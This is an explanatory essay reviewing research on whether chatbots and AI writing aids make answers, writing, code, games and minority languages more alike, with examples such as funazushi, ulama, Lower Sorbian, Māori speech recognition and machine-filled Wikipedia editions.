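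An example from Khan and colleagues shows how easily a test can create the preference it is meant to measure. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries and found unequal values when the model had to choose a side. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

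They accept that such tests may be sound in narrow cases, and recommend that researchers publish their plans before running the tests. They also found that a country's position on one or two value dimensions does little to predict its position on the others, for people as well as for models. This is another reason not to draw conclusions about cooking or sport from questions about trust and religion.

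The gains in *Aligned but Flattened* look unreliable beside these results, because an effect of 0.114 is 11.4 points on a 100-point scale and the gains ranged from only 1.7 to 11.9 points. The losses of diversity are more convincing, since they occurred in all twelve runs and ranged from 11 to 28 points. But a model whose answers change erratically with the prompt will also look diverse, so an unknown share of what fine-tuning removed may have been noise.

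Even without fine-tuning, a model can match a country's values reasonably well while giving similar answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with survey data on six dimensions of value. The models placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, whereas the real countries looked markedly different. Such a model would score well by accident on a country whose people are near the middle. The paper proposes judging a model's match to a country together with how far its answers move from the global average.

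### Rivers and thieves

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that switching chatbots may not add much variety. They put 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. The average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models it was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same self-help motto word for word.

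Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61 per cent above 0.8 among all pairs of answers from one model, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is still well above 20 to 32 per cent, so the sameness is real, but it is considerably smaller than it first appeared.

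Counting ideas avoids the trouble with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to a request for a metaphor about time and had a language model record what each one compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent used a river. A thief came second, with 4.5 per cent. The answers contained 144 different comparisons, but 66 of these appeared only in answers from one model that kept producing long lists.

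In a repeat of the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river as the comparison. This is better evidence about the systems people use than the results from the six small models. It also suggests that models can still produce niche forms, but that someone who asks only once is very likely to get the most common one.

People might say "river" just as often, since the comparison goes back at least to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, but nobody has figures for how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online and gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

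Jiang and colleagues collected human judgements of the models' answers, with 25 people rating each one. Reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. This is a problem for a learned target, because tastes differ between two decent carp recipes and neither answer is wrong.

### The stage at which variety disappears

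Developers train a chatbot in several stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on examples of requests and good answers. After that, they usually train it on the preferences of human or AI judges.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether preference training reduces the diversity of models' answers. It compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, in which one of each pair had received this training and the other had not. Each model played 150 people and named the colour it associated with each of 199 words. Scores were higher when answers varied more between people than within one person's answers, as they would in a population with real differences of view. Real people scored 15.8, and no model reached that. In most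 pairs the model with preference training scored the same as the other or lower, though Gemma was partly an exception.

In a second test, the question was which of two things is more like a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Models with preference training again gave less varied answers. People differed more about politicians than about animals, but the models mostly did not. Putting irrelevant or scrambled sentences before the question increased variety more than describing a person for the model to play did, which suggests that much of the models' variation had little to do with the person described.

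Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the loss to an earlier stage. They followed four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters through the later stages of training, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the stages after that made them only slightly more similar.

They then tested whether instruction tuning creates the sameness or brings out what the model learned in pre-training. They trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor but never mentioned time or rivers. When they asked the model for metaphors about five new subjects, it clearly favoured one metaphor for each of four subjects. For time, it favoured the river, a preference that must have come from pre-training.

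The effect of adding one example to the training data depended heavily on what the model already favoured. One more example of its favourite comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the subject. When the added example used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share stayed between 1 and 12 per cent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. The model picked up such an unusual comparison only after five to seven copies of the example.

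This puts niche forms at a disadvantage, because one good example of a rare dish may have no effect, while one more example of a popular dish makes it more popular. The result agrees with the arithmetic of pooled preferences, in which training multiplies the odds the starting model gives. Seven copies are not many, but they made up about 0.7 per cent of the examples, which would be 7,000 in a training set of a million. A developer could manage that for a few dozen forms, but hardly for every village's local dish. Whether the share or the number of copies matters remains untested.

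Fortier and colleagues also found that a base model's metaphors could be varied or uniform, depending on the prompt. When Llama simply completed a sentence beginning "time is", it compared time to things as odd as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. Under the same conditions, two other base models most often compared time to a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of cases.

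They conclude that the sameness is latent in the base model and that later training may not be able to remove it. But the rubber band was in the base model too. For a person using the finished chatbot, the variety disappears when the model learns to act as an assistant, even if the favourite was there from the start. The experiments cover only five subjects for metaphors. If a form is missing from the training data, later training has no variety to hide.

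### Knowing a form and offering it

In the newer set of time metaphors, 132 of the 750 answers offered several comparisons instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues found 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in the answers that offered several. The effective number of comparisons (order-1 Hill number) was 6.2 across all answers but only 1.9 across those that gave a single metaphor. The models could produce the rare comparisons but left them out when they followed the request for one good answer.

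Asking for originality helped less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid whatever most models would produce. With the best one, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were impossible to classify. They did not check the quality of the new answers. For a niche form, a list seems better, because it can include funazushi without withholding fried carp from people who want it.

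Most tests of cultural knowledge name the form they ask about or at least point to it. Dev and colleagues, the Google researchers who wrote the vocabulary of culture, list earlier work on each of its topics, without claiming to be complete. They name seven works for cuisine, four for communication and only two for sport. One of these, the BLEnD test of everyday knowledge, covers both food and sport, and they cite it as evidence that models fail to answer culturally specific questions accurately. Ulama is therefore in a worse position than funazushi, because fewer tests cover sport and a test of well-known sports could easily miss a game that a few villages play.

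Dev and colleagues want answers to be accurate and also to reflect a culture's variety, but a model can manage one without the other. It could know a thousand dishes and score full marks for accuracy, while its answers to open requests came from the same forty. The two abilities need different questions:

| | Asking about the form | Asking for a list | Leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funazushi | What is funazushi? | What do people around Lake Biwa make from carp? | What can I cook with this carp? |
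| Ulama | How do people play ulama? | Which ball games come from Mexico? | What game could my class learn? |
| Lower Sorbian | How do I say "good morning" in Lower Sorbian? | Which languages do people speak in eastern Germany? | Which language course could I take in Cottbus? |
| BBC Alba | What does BBC Alba broadcast? | Which television channels are Scottish? | What could I watch tonight? |

Language coverage has the same problem. Dev and colleagues warn that a model which converses fluently in a local language can give a false impression that it understands the culture. A translation system could also support Lower Sorbian while the same company's chatbot answers every Lower Sorbian speaker in German unless asked not to. The number of languages a system accepts measures only the first column.

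The last column is hard to test for very rare forms. If a form's fair share of answers is 0.01 per cent, a researcher would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, even if the model offered it exactly as often as it should. The researcher would need far fewer if the requests came from a place where the form is more common. For requests from beside Lake Biwa, the fair share of funazushi might be one answer in ten, so 29 answers would be enough.

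### Following 200 forms through training

Researchers could find out at which stage of training rare forms are lost by testing a single model at every stage. The OLMo and Tülu models that Fortier and colleagues studied allow this and come in more than one size. Researchers would choose perhaps 200 dishes, games, languages and broadcasters, some with millions of followers and some with a few dozen, and have practitioners check the facts. At each stage they would ask the model all three kinds of question, vary the format, and record the probabilities as well as the answers. Base models can't follow instructions, so their questions would have to be written as sentences to complete.

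They would also need people's answers to the same questions. Online answers may come from a chatbot, so somebody would have to ask in person, at fish markets around the lake or after a match in Sinaloa. That would be slow, but without it nobody could tell whether a model that never mentions funazushi differs from the people who live around the lake.

If the base model can't describe a form, the cause is the data, and changing the later training won't help until somebody supplies a description. If the base model can describe the form and sometimes offers it but the finished chatbot never does, the cause is the later training, and the researchers could add a few examples for half of the lost forms to see whether those come back. If the chatbot offers each form about as often as local people do, training has lost nothing, and developers would have to decide whether it should offer some forms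 more often than that.

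## Does using AI make what people write, watch and play more alike?

A chatbot that nearly always compares time to a river does little harm to variety if its users don't adopt the comparison. Whether users adopt a chatbot's ideas is easiest to check in writing, because researchers can give an AI to some writers but not others and compare the texts.

### Sushi and biryani

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote short essays in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

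The researchers used embeddings to compare people's texts on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Similarity also rose by 0.33 standard deviations between two Americans and by 0.26 between two Indians. Unlike the road between the two valleys, which at least increased variety inside each valley, AI use made texts more alike both within each group and between the groups.

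Text length can inflate similarity scores from embeddings, but the texts in all the groups were about equally long. A bigger weakness is that the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people, so the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

The Indians' writing seems to have shifted more than the Americans'. Indians using AI wrote 0.22 standard deviations more like Americans writing without it, while Americans using AI wrote 0.12 more like unaided Indians. A simple program could identify the writer's country from the leave email 83 per cent of the time without AI. With AI it was right 60 per cent of the time, when always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

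The AI had less effect on what people chose to write about. Its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three essays by Indians who used the AI and in none by those who didn't. Its first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was about the same with AI (13.9 per cent) as without it (12.5 per cent). The share who chose an Indian public figure was lower with AI (44 per cent) than without it (54 per cent), but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

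More of the loss was in the details. One Indian writing without AI described making chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with AI, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and said only that the Hyderabadi version was delicious and rich in spices. Both essays would count as biryani in a tally of dishes, but only the first would help somebody cook a regional version.

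Indians using AI repeated words less, so by this measure each of their essays was more varied. But this only brought them to the American level, so a clear difference between the two countries disappeared.

The suggestions were useful to the Indian participants, who finished 35 per cent faster with them. They accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans, and the AI wrote about half of their text. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends this research to whole drafts, which people can send without typing anything themselves.

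### Ten invented storytellers

An earlier experiment found that AI ideas improved individual writers' stories but made the stories less varied as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one plot idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest got none. Readers who didn't know which writers had used AI rated the stories from the five-idea group 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than those written without AI. The least creative writers' ratings improved the most.

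But the stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six such comparisons from four studies and found that help from AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. The pooled estimate stayed negative when any one comparison was left out, but the size of the effect varied a lot between comparisons. The paper also found that AI raised the creativity of individuals' work by 0.27 standard deviations.

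In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that the stories had converged because every writer got ideas from the same prompt. When they ran that sort of prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had the AI write as ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes, and the similarity between plots by different characters was 83.

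In Wan and Kalman's version of the experiment, with 97 stories, people who could use these plots wrote stories no more alike than those of people without AI. One of their analyses found slightly more variety in the group offered a single plot. The study was small, and they calculate that it had only a 55 per cent chance of detecting differences of the size they saw. Even so, they estimate that offering one plot lowered similarity by 0.49 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier rise of 0.87. The sameness seems to come largely from giving everybody the same ideas, which developers can avoid.

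This is encouraging for variety, but less so for niche forms. The AI made up both the characters and the plots. The most distinctive character was "Carlos from the Caribbean", whose plots stood out for jokes such as an alien language of inflatable balloon animals. These plots made the collection more varied, but they may not have contained anything a Caribbean storyteller would recognise.

### Seed 42

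In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) objects that research of this kind rarely separates how people express ideas from the ideas themselves. He studied computer code, where the two are easier to tell apart. On the website Kaggle, competitors work on the same data problem and many publish their programs. Burtch compared 61,565 of these programs, from 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

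His simplest example is the "seed", a starting number that programs using randomness often set so that other people can reproduce the result. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the submissions that set a seed used 42. In Burtch's regression, the monthly growth in this share about quadrupled after ChatGPT appeared, from 0.31 to 1.23 percentage points. He writes that it roughly tripled to 0.92, but 0.92 is the amount added to the earlier rate.

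He then measured similarity in two ways. One compares the words and pairs of words in the code, giving rare ones more weight. The other uses an embedding designed to recognise what code does. He checked both measures on artificial programs. The embedding grouped programs that used the same method with different variable names, while the word measure grouped programs that used the same names with different methods.

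Burtch found that the wording of competition submissions became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but found no significant convergence in approach. The same pattern held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of newcomers doesn't explain it. The convergence was strongest in routine parts such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. Competitors' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not converge.

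The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is a little weaker than it sounds. The average distance between submissions in wording fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. The estimated fall for approach was 0.0007, but the margin of error extends to 0.0021, so approaches might have been converging just as fast. The difference is clearer in Burtch's other measure, an order-1 Hill number for the independent directions in which submissions vary, which fell for wording but not for approach. But in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were slightly closer together on average. Together, these results suggest that AI affected approach less than wording, but they don't rule out some effect on approach.

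Burtch attributes this to people keeping some choices and delegating others. A competitor tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the seed, so the assistant fills in its default. The biryani essays fit this explanation well, because the participants chose the dish and the AI supplied many of the adjectives. But Kaggle also rewards people for finding an approach others have missed. Someone who only wants dinner has no such incentive and may delegate the choice of dish as well.

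### When the form is what people value

Form and content need separate measures of similarity. Hardly anyone minds if everyone in a Kaggle contest uses the same variable names, but in a language the wording itself is at risk. If all Lower Sorbian speakers switched to German but kept sending the same messages, a measure of ideas would show no loss, although the language would have disappeared from their messages. A developer relying on a single similarity score could therefore miss the loss.

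If AI makes people's cooking more alike, that may be both a loss and a benefit. Suppose 50 households making funazushi all ask an AI assistant how much salt to use and how long to ferment the fish. If it always gives the same answer, all 50 still make the dish, but the differences between their versions disappear. The makers might care about those differences more than outsiders do. They might also welcome a reliable recipe, just as an agreed spelling makes it easier to print textbooks in a small language.

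An AI's suggestions can also change what people write about, even when people don't accept its words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that when an AI's suggestions raised a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the person's finished essay. This remained true after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly, possibly because people can keep thinking about a topic after rejecting a sentence about it.

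So it matters which topics a model raises. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and finished models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each. The large finished models mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did, and social or political change and alternative economic systems less often. On poverty and homelessness, the finished models favoured retraining and a universal basic income, and rarely proposed reforms affecting landlords.

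Peter and colleagues found that the odds of renewable energy appearing were about 45 times higher in the large models' answers. They describe this as 45 times more likely, but a topic that appeared in half of a base model's answers would rise to 98 per cent, less than double. The increase is still clear, although it did not hold for every topic. Finished versions of the open models mentioned nuclear energy less than their base models did, while the newer commercial models mentioned it much more often.

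A small model trained on climate questions stayed closest to the base models in variety, though its output also neglected alternative economic systems. A model trained on one region's food might likewise offer more local dishes than a general chatbot. Peter and colleagues measured only the models' output, and Bhat and colleagues measured only what people write after seeing suggestions. A study of cuisine would need to follow the same dishes from the model's training, through its output, to the user's text.

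### What years of shared assistance could do

Most of these experiments cover one short session. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how continued use of an assistant would affect people's language in the long run.

In the model, a writing style is a set of shares, such as how often a person uses a local word and how often the standard one. Everyone has a preferred style, which never changes. Each time people write, they move part of the way from their current style towards a target:

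target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly people conform to the assistant. If the assistant is the same for everyone and never changes, each person eventually reaches their own target. At λ = 1, everyone writes exactly like the assistant. At λ = 0.5, any two people differ half as much as they would if both followed their own preferences.

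If the developers keep retraining the shared assistant on what its users write, and everyone conforms equally, the assistant's style settles at the average of their preferred styles. Retraining changes the style on which people converge, but the difference between any two users still shrinks by half.

Personalised assistants can leave people further apart. Each one learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone, and ρ is the user's share of that learning. The difference between two people then settles at this fraction of the difference between their preferences:

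(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ).

At ρ = 0 this is the same as for a shared assistant. At ρ = 1 the fraction is 1, so people return to their preferred styles.

Suppose a villager prefers the local word for a dish 90 per cent of the time, while 99 other users prefer it only 10 per cent of the time. Everyone has λ = 0.5, and the unchanging assistant uses the word 10 per cent of the time. The shares settle here:

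| Assistant | Villager | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, never changes | 50% | 10% |
| Shared, learns from all users | 50.4% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, ρ = 0.5 | 63.6% | 10.3% |
| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 90% | 10% |

An assistant that learns from all its users hardly helps the villager, who is only one of a hundred. Small groups face the same difficulty when developers pool preferences. The villager's usage stays the same only if the assistant learns from nobody else.

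Children learn their preferences from the adults around them, so the model's assumption that preferences never change makes its predictions for small languages and dialects too optimistic. If the villager's children heard the word 50 per cent of the time at home and came to prefer it that often, the unchanging assistant would reduce their use of it to 30 per cent. Their own children would then use it 20 per cent of the time.

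Thejaswi and colleagues also model people choosing how much to conform, which they call λ. Conforming makes writing easier for others to understand, but people also value being true to their own style and standing out. If those three benefits have weights of 3, 1 and 1, each person chooses λ = 2/3, while the group would do best at λ = 1/2. People conform too much because standing out depends on being different from others, and each person who conforms makes that harder for everyone else.

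The "price of monoculture" is the diversity under the choice that is best for the group, divided by the diversity under the choice people make. Diversity is measured by average squared distance. In this example the price is 2.25. If nobody cares about standing out, it is 1 and convergence does no harm. The theory describes a situation like that of the Sorbian families who each switched to German and ended up worse off. But Thejaswi and colleagues tested it only on simulated writers, so nobody knows what λ is for real people or whether it stays constant.

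### Gaelic drama and machine-made songs

Full personalisation protects the villager's word but doesn't bring it to anyone new. That is a drawback for a broadcaster like BBC Alba, which may want to reach people who have never heard Gaelic.

In 2022, Andres Ferraro, Gustavo Ferreira, Fernando Diaz and Georgina Born proposed a measure of such reach, called commonality, based on the ideals of public service broadcasting. It reflects the chance that recommendations will familiarise every user with chosen kinds of content. If two of ten viewers speak Gaelic, a system that shows Gaelic drama only to those two scores 0, however much they enjoy it. A system that gives each of the ten an independent 80 per cent chance of becoming familiar with Gaelic drama scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

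Commonality rewards exposure that personalisation would remove, but like any written target, it doesn't help a channel that nobody lists. Viewers may also resent being shown programmes in a language they don't understand.

Evidence from music suggests that global platforms don't always make countries more alike. Pablo Bello and David Garcia reported in 2021 that national Spotify charts had grown more different from one another since 2017. This is encouraging for national music industries, but the charts include only the most popular songs. More Italian hits in Italy would not mean more songs in Friulian, and a local song can sound just like American rap. It's also unclear from the charts whether recommendations caused the change, since the mix of people using streaming was changing too.

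AI-made music is growing faster in catalogues than in people's listening. The French streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new uploads. They accounted for about 0.5 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent. On those figures, AI-generated tracks had replaced very little of what people chose to hear, but they could still make it harder for listeners to discover a new Gaelic singer.

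### Go openings and three-point shots

In games, people can use AI to find the moves that work best. Professional players of the board game Go began studying with AI after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They reported in 2023 that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and made previously unseen moves more often.

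This is good evidence that AI can make human play more inventive. But it compares today's moves with past moves, not today's players with each other. If every professional adopted the same new opening, their play would differ from past play but be uniform at any one tournament. Some players have complained that openings now look much alike. Even if they are right, the finding could still hold, because openings recur often enough for players to memorise them, and games can still branch into new positions afterwards. Researchers would have to measure the variety of openings within each year to test whether openings have become more alike.

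Basketball shows that optimisation can narrow a game without AI. A shot from just inside the three-point line earns 0.8 points on average if it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while one from just outside earns 1.08 if it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Teams in the NBA, the main American league, attempted about three three-point shots per game in 1979–80, the first season with the line, and about 35 in 2023–24.

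The effect on variety need not go in one direction. In this invented example, the last column is the chance that two shots picked at random come from different areas:

| | Near the basket | Middle distance | Three-point range | Chance of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Later | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.66 |
| Latest | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.59 |

The three-point shot first adds variety to basketball, then removes some as the middle-distance shot becomes rare. A league can respond by moving the line or changing what a shot is worth. Ulama has no such league, so if a coaching app taught every village the same winning style, the players would have to agree among themselves to keep their own styles.

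### Separating AI from everything else

If AI coaching had reached basketball in 2012, a researcher comparing play before and after would probably have blamed it for the rush to three-pointers. Burtch's study has the same weakness. He checked that newcomers weren't responsible and that the convergence was correlated with signs of AI use, but competitors who use AI may differ from the rest in other ways. Experiments with random assignment avoid this problem, though most have lasted minutes, with each participant treated as if they wrote alone.

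A better design would randomly assign whole communities and follow them for a few years. For example, 20 cooking clubs could get an ordinary shared assistant, 20 a personalised one, and 20 none. Assigning clubs instead of individuals matters because members copy one another's recipes. The researchers would record the variety of dishes and the details of each recipe separately, starting a year before any club gets an assistant.

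If recipes became 6 points more alike in the clubs with the shared assistant and 4 points more alike in those without one, the wider trend would account for 4 points and the assistant for 2. If recipes in the clubs with personalised assistants also became only 4 points more alike, that would support the idea that personalisation preserves differences, as Thejaswi and colleagues predict. At the end, everyone could cook a dish and write down the recipe without AI, to show whether the AI had changed their habits or only the texts it helped with.

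It may be hard to find clubs whose members will avoid AI for years. A company could run a much easier experiment by giving every club an AI assistant and randomly varying the default, so that some assistants suggest the most common recipe and others first ask how people cook the dish locally. This would show how much of the sameness developers could remove by changing a default, though not the total effect of AI.

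## Does recording or generating a practice keep it alive?

An AI could help every cooking club in Japan write an excellent recipe for funazushi while the number of households that make the dish kept falling. Preserving a cultural form can mean that a record of it survives, that an AI can reproduce it, or that people still practise and teach it. One can happen without the others. A chatbot can write passable Latin, although no child has learned it from their parents for more than a thousand years. Villagers may still cure fish by a method that nobody has written down.

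Researchers could measure each outcome for a language, a dish and a game:

| | A record survives | An AI can reproduce it | People practise and teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Sorbian | Hours of transcribed conversation, with each speaker's age and village | Share of its sentences that speakers from a given village accept as their own way of talking | Number of children under ten who speak it daily with an adult |
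| Funazushi | Number of households whose whole process somebody has filmed | Share of makers who, tasting blind, accept a dish that a newcomer made from its instructions | Number of households that made it this year, and of people under 40 who can make it alone |
| Ulama | Number of villages whose rules and matches somebody has recorded | Share of disputed points on which it rules as that village's players would | Number of matches this year, and of children who still play after two years |

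The measures in the middle column need practitioners as judges. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, the linguist Emily Bender says that generated text may seem authentic to an outsider when an Indigenous speaker can hear the difference. So once the last speakers of a language have died, nobody can check whether an AI still uses it correctly.

A record is still worth having, because people have occasionally rebuilt a practice from one. Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had gone more than a century without native speakers when Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began reviving it in the 1990s from old deeds, letters and a Bible translation. Baird's daughter grew up speaking it. The documents made this possible, but it also took a family willing to use the language at home.

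### Māori speech and who controls it

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has used its own recordings to build tools, including a speech recogniser that turns spoken Māori into text. The station started by collecting more than 300 hours of speech with matching text in ten days (Mahelona and Jones 2020, *Indigenous ASR*). It now uses the recogniser to transcribe archived recordings of native speakers faster, which improves the record.

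*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate, the number of mistakes relative to the number of words spoken, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The station also changed the type of model, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), a page from the chip company Nvidia, gives an accuracy of 92 per cent, which is close to the station's own figure but may come from another test or version.

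One failure shows why speakers need to check these numbers. The recogniser was losing text whenever a second person began to speak, so the team trained a new version. The error rate improved, but the language specialists noticed that the model no longer recognised a local pronunciation. Native speakers in the region often say *hakarongo* for "to listen", though everyone spells it *whakarongo*. Earlier versions had handled this pronunciation, but the new one transcribed *whakamua*, "forward", as the meaningless *haka mua*.

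An overall error rate can easily hide such a loss. In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 words, the old model makes 130 mistakes. The new model fixes 50 of them but gets 20 regional words wrong that the old one got right. The error rate falls from 13 to 10 per cent, but the new model serves the station's own listeners worse.

Te Hiku Media held the model back. It would have released a version that only confused two tense markers, since either could be grammatical, but it would not compromise on the regional pronunciation. The team suspected that 930 added hours of English had taught the model to connect an "h" sound too strongly with the letter h. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The problem went away, and the error rate fell further.

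The station could make this decision because it answers to its speakers. It belongs collectively to five tribes of the Far North, according to RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. RNZ let the station use old recordings on conditions that included no financial gain and no reuse beyond what they had agreed. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, and the station's *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids using its tools for discrimination or surveillance. These arrangements are close to the CARE principles.

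Control matters more for a synthetic Māori voice than for a recording, because the synthetic voice can say things the original speaker never said. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a voice model that the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has not released to the public. He is discussing its guardianship with the three tribes of Katipa, the woman whose voice the model reproduces. A company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the model will need other funding.

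None of these measures counts new speakers or hours of conversation. The station's Rongo app comes closer to helping people speak. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes it as a tool for practising Māori pronunciation. To judge its effect, researchers would need to know how many of its users go on to speak Māori with other people.

### What Hakka and Icelandic have at stake

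Hakka is a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan have been shifting to Mandarin. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) asks whether AI could bring Hakka back into mainstream life. Chang offers a framework and eight propositions for other researchers to test, but did not build a system or measure anything.

The most useful proposition is that people who can and want to speak Hakka will switch to Mandarin more often if an assistant works worse in Hakka. They might do so without valuing Hakka any less. Chang cites research that linked earlier losses of Hakka between generations to television, migration away from Hakka areas and marriage outside the group, so a new medium could plausibly matter too. But people also switch languages for their own reasons, and Chang would count only the switching that poor technology causes.

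Small languages often get worse service. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on Diff, a blog for the volunteers behind Wikipedia, explains that Hindi can take two to three times as many tokens as English to express the same meaning. This makes each request slower and more expensive, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000 or so living languages lack support even in mainstream devices, browsers and applications.

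Chang also describes a possible loop in which people write less Hakka, AI produces more of it in a standardised form, and later models learn from that output. Earlier research found that models trained repeatedly on synthetic text lose variety, but Chang warns that this is evidence about models and that how it relates to what communities do is still an open question. Human correction or new recordings could interrupt the loop. Chang adds that even good tools cannot replace families passing the language on.

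Children in Iceland still learn Icelandic at home and school, but there is concern that they will use English with their devices. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it was working with the Icelandic company Miðeind, and that about 40 volunteers were helping to improve GPT-4's Icelandic by judging its answers. CADE's *Cultural diversity* mentions the partnership as a way to preserve Icelandic but gives no results. It adds that such work matters most for languages without a writing system, which does not apply to Icelandic, whose written literature includes medieval sagas.

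Chang's proposition suggests measuring the share of tasks that Icelanders do in Icelandic when an English version is one tap away. This is more relevant than the quality of the AI's answers in Icelandic, which would show only whether the AI had improved. If the share rose after the model improved and stayed up once the novelty had worn off, the work would have helped people use the language. But many Icelanders might choose English anyway because their games and films are in English.

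### Articles without writers

Wikipedia has separate editions in more than 300 languages, and machines have filled some of them with text. Nearly all of the six million or more articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, come from a single automatic program, according to Diff. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reviews a study that found a similar pattern in Low German:

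| | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low German, January 2018 | 27,342 | 52 | 526 |
| Low German, March 2021 | 85,467 | 70 | 1,221 |
| Gujarati, May 2026 | about 30,800 | 84 | 367 |

The Low German edition more than tripled in size but gained only 18 active users. An AI told to increase the amount of Low German online would have counted this as a success. The study's publisher has a poor reputation, but the basic figures are simple counts.

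The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia did worse, and in September 2025 Wikipedia's Language Committee agreed to close it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a young German who had become obsessed with Greenland after a teenage visit, took over the edition when it had about 1,500 articles and began by deleting almost all of them.

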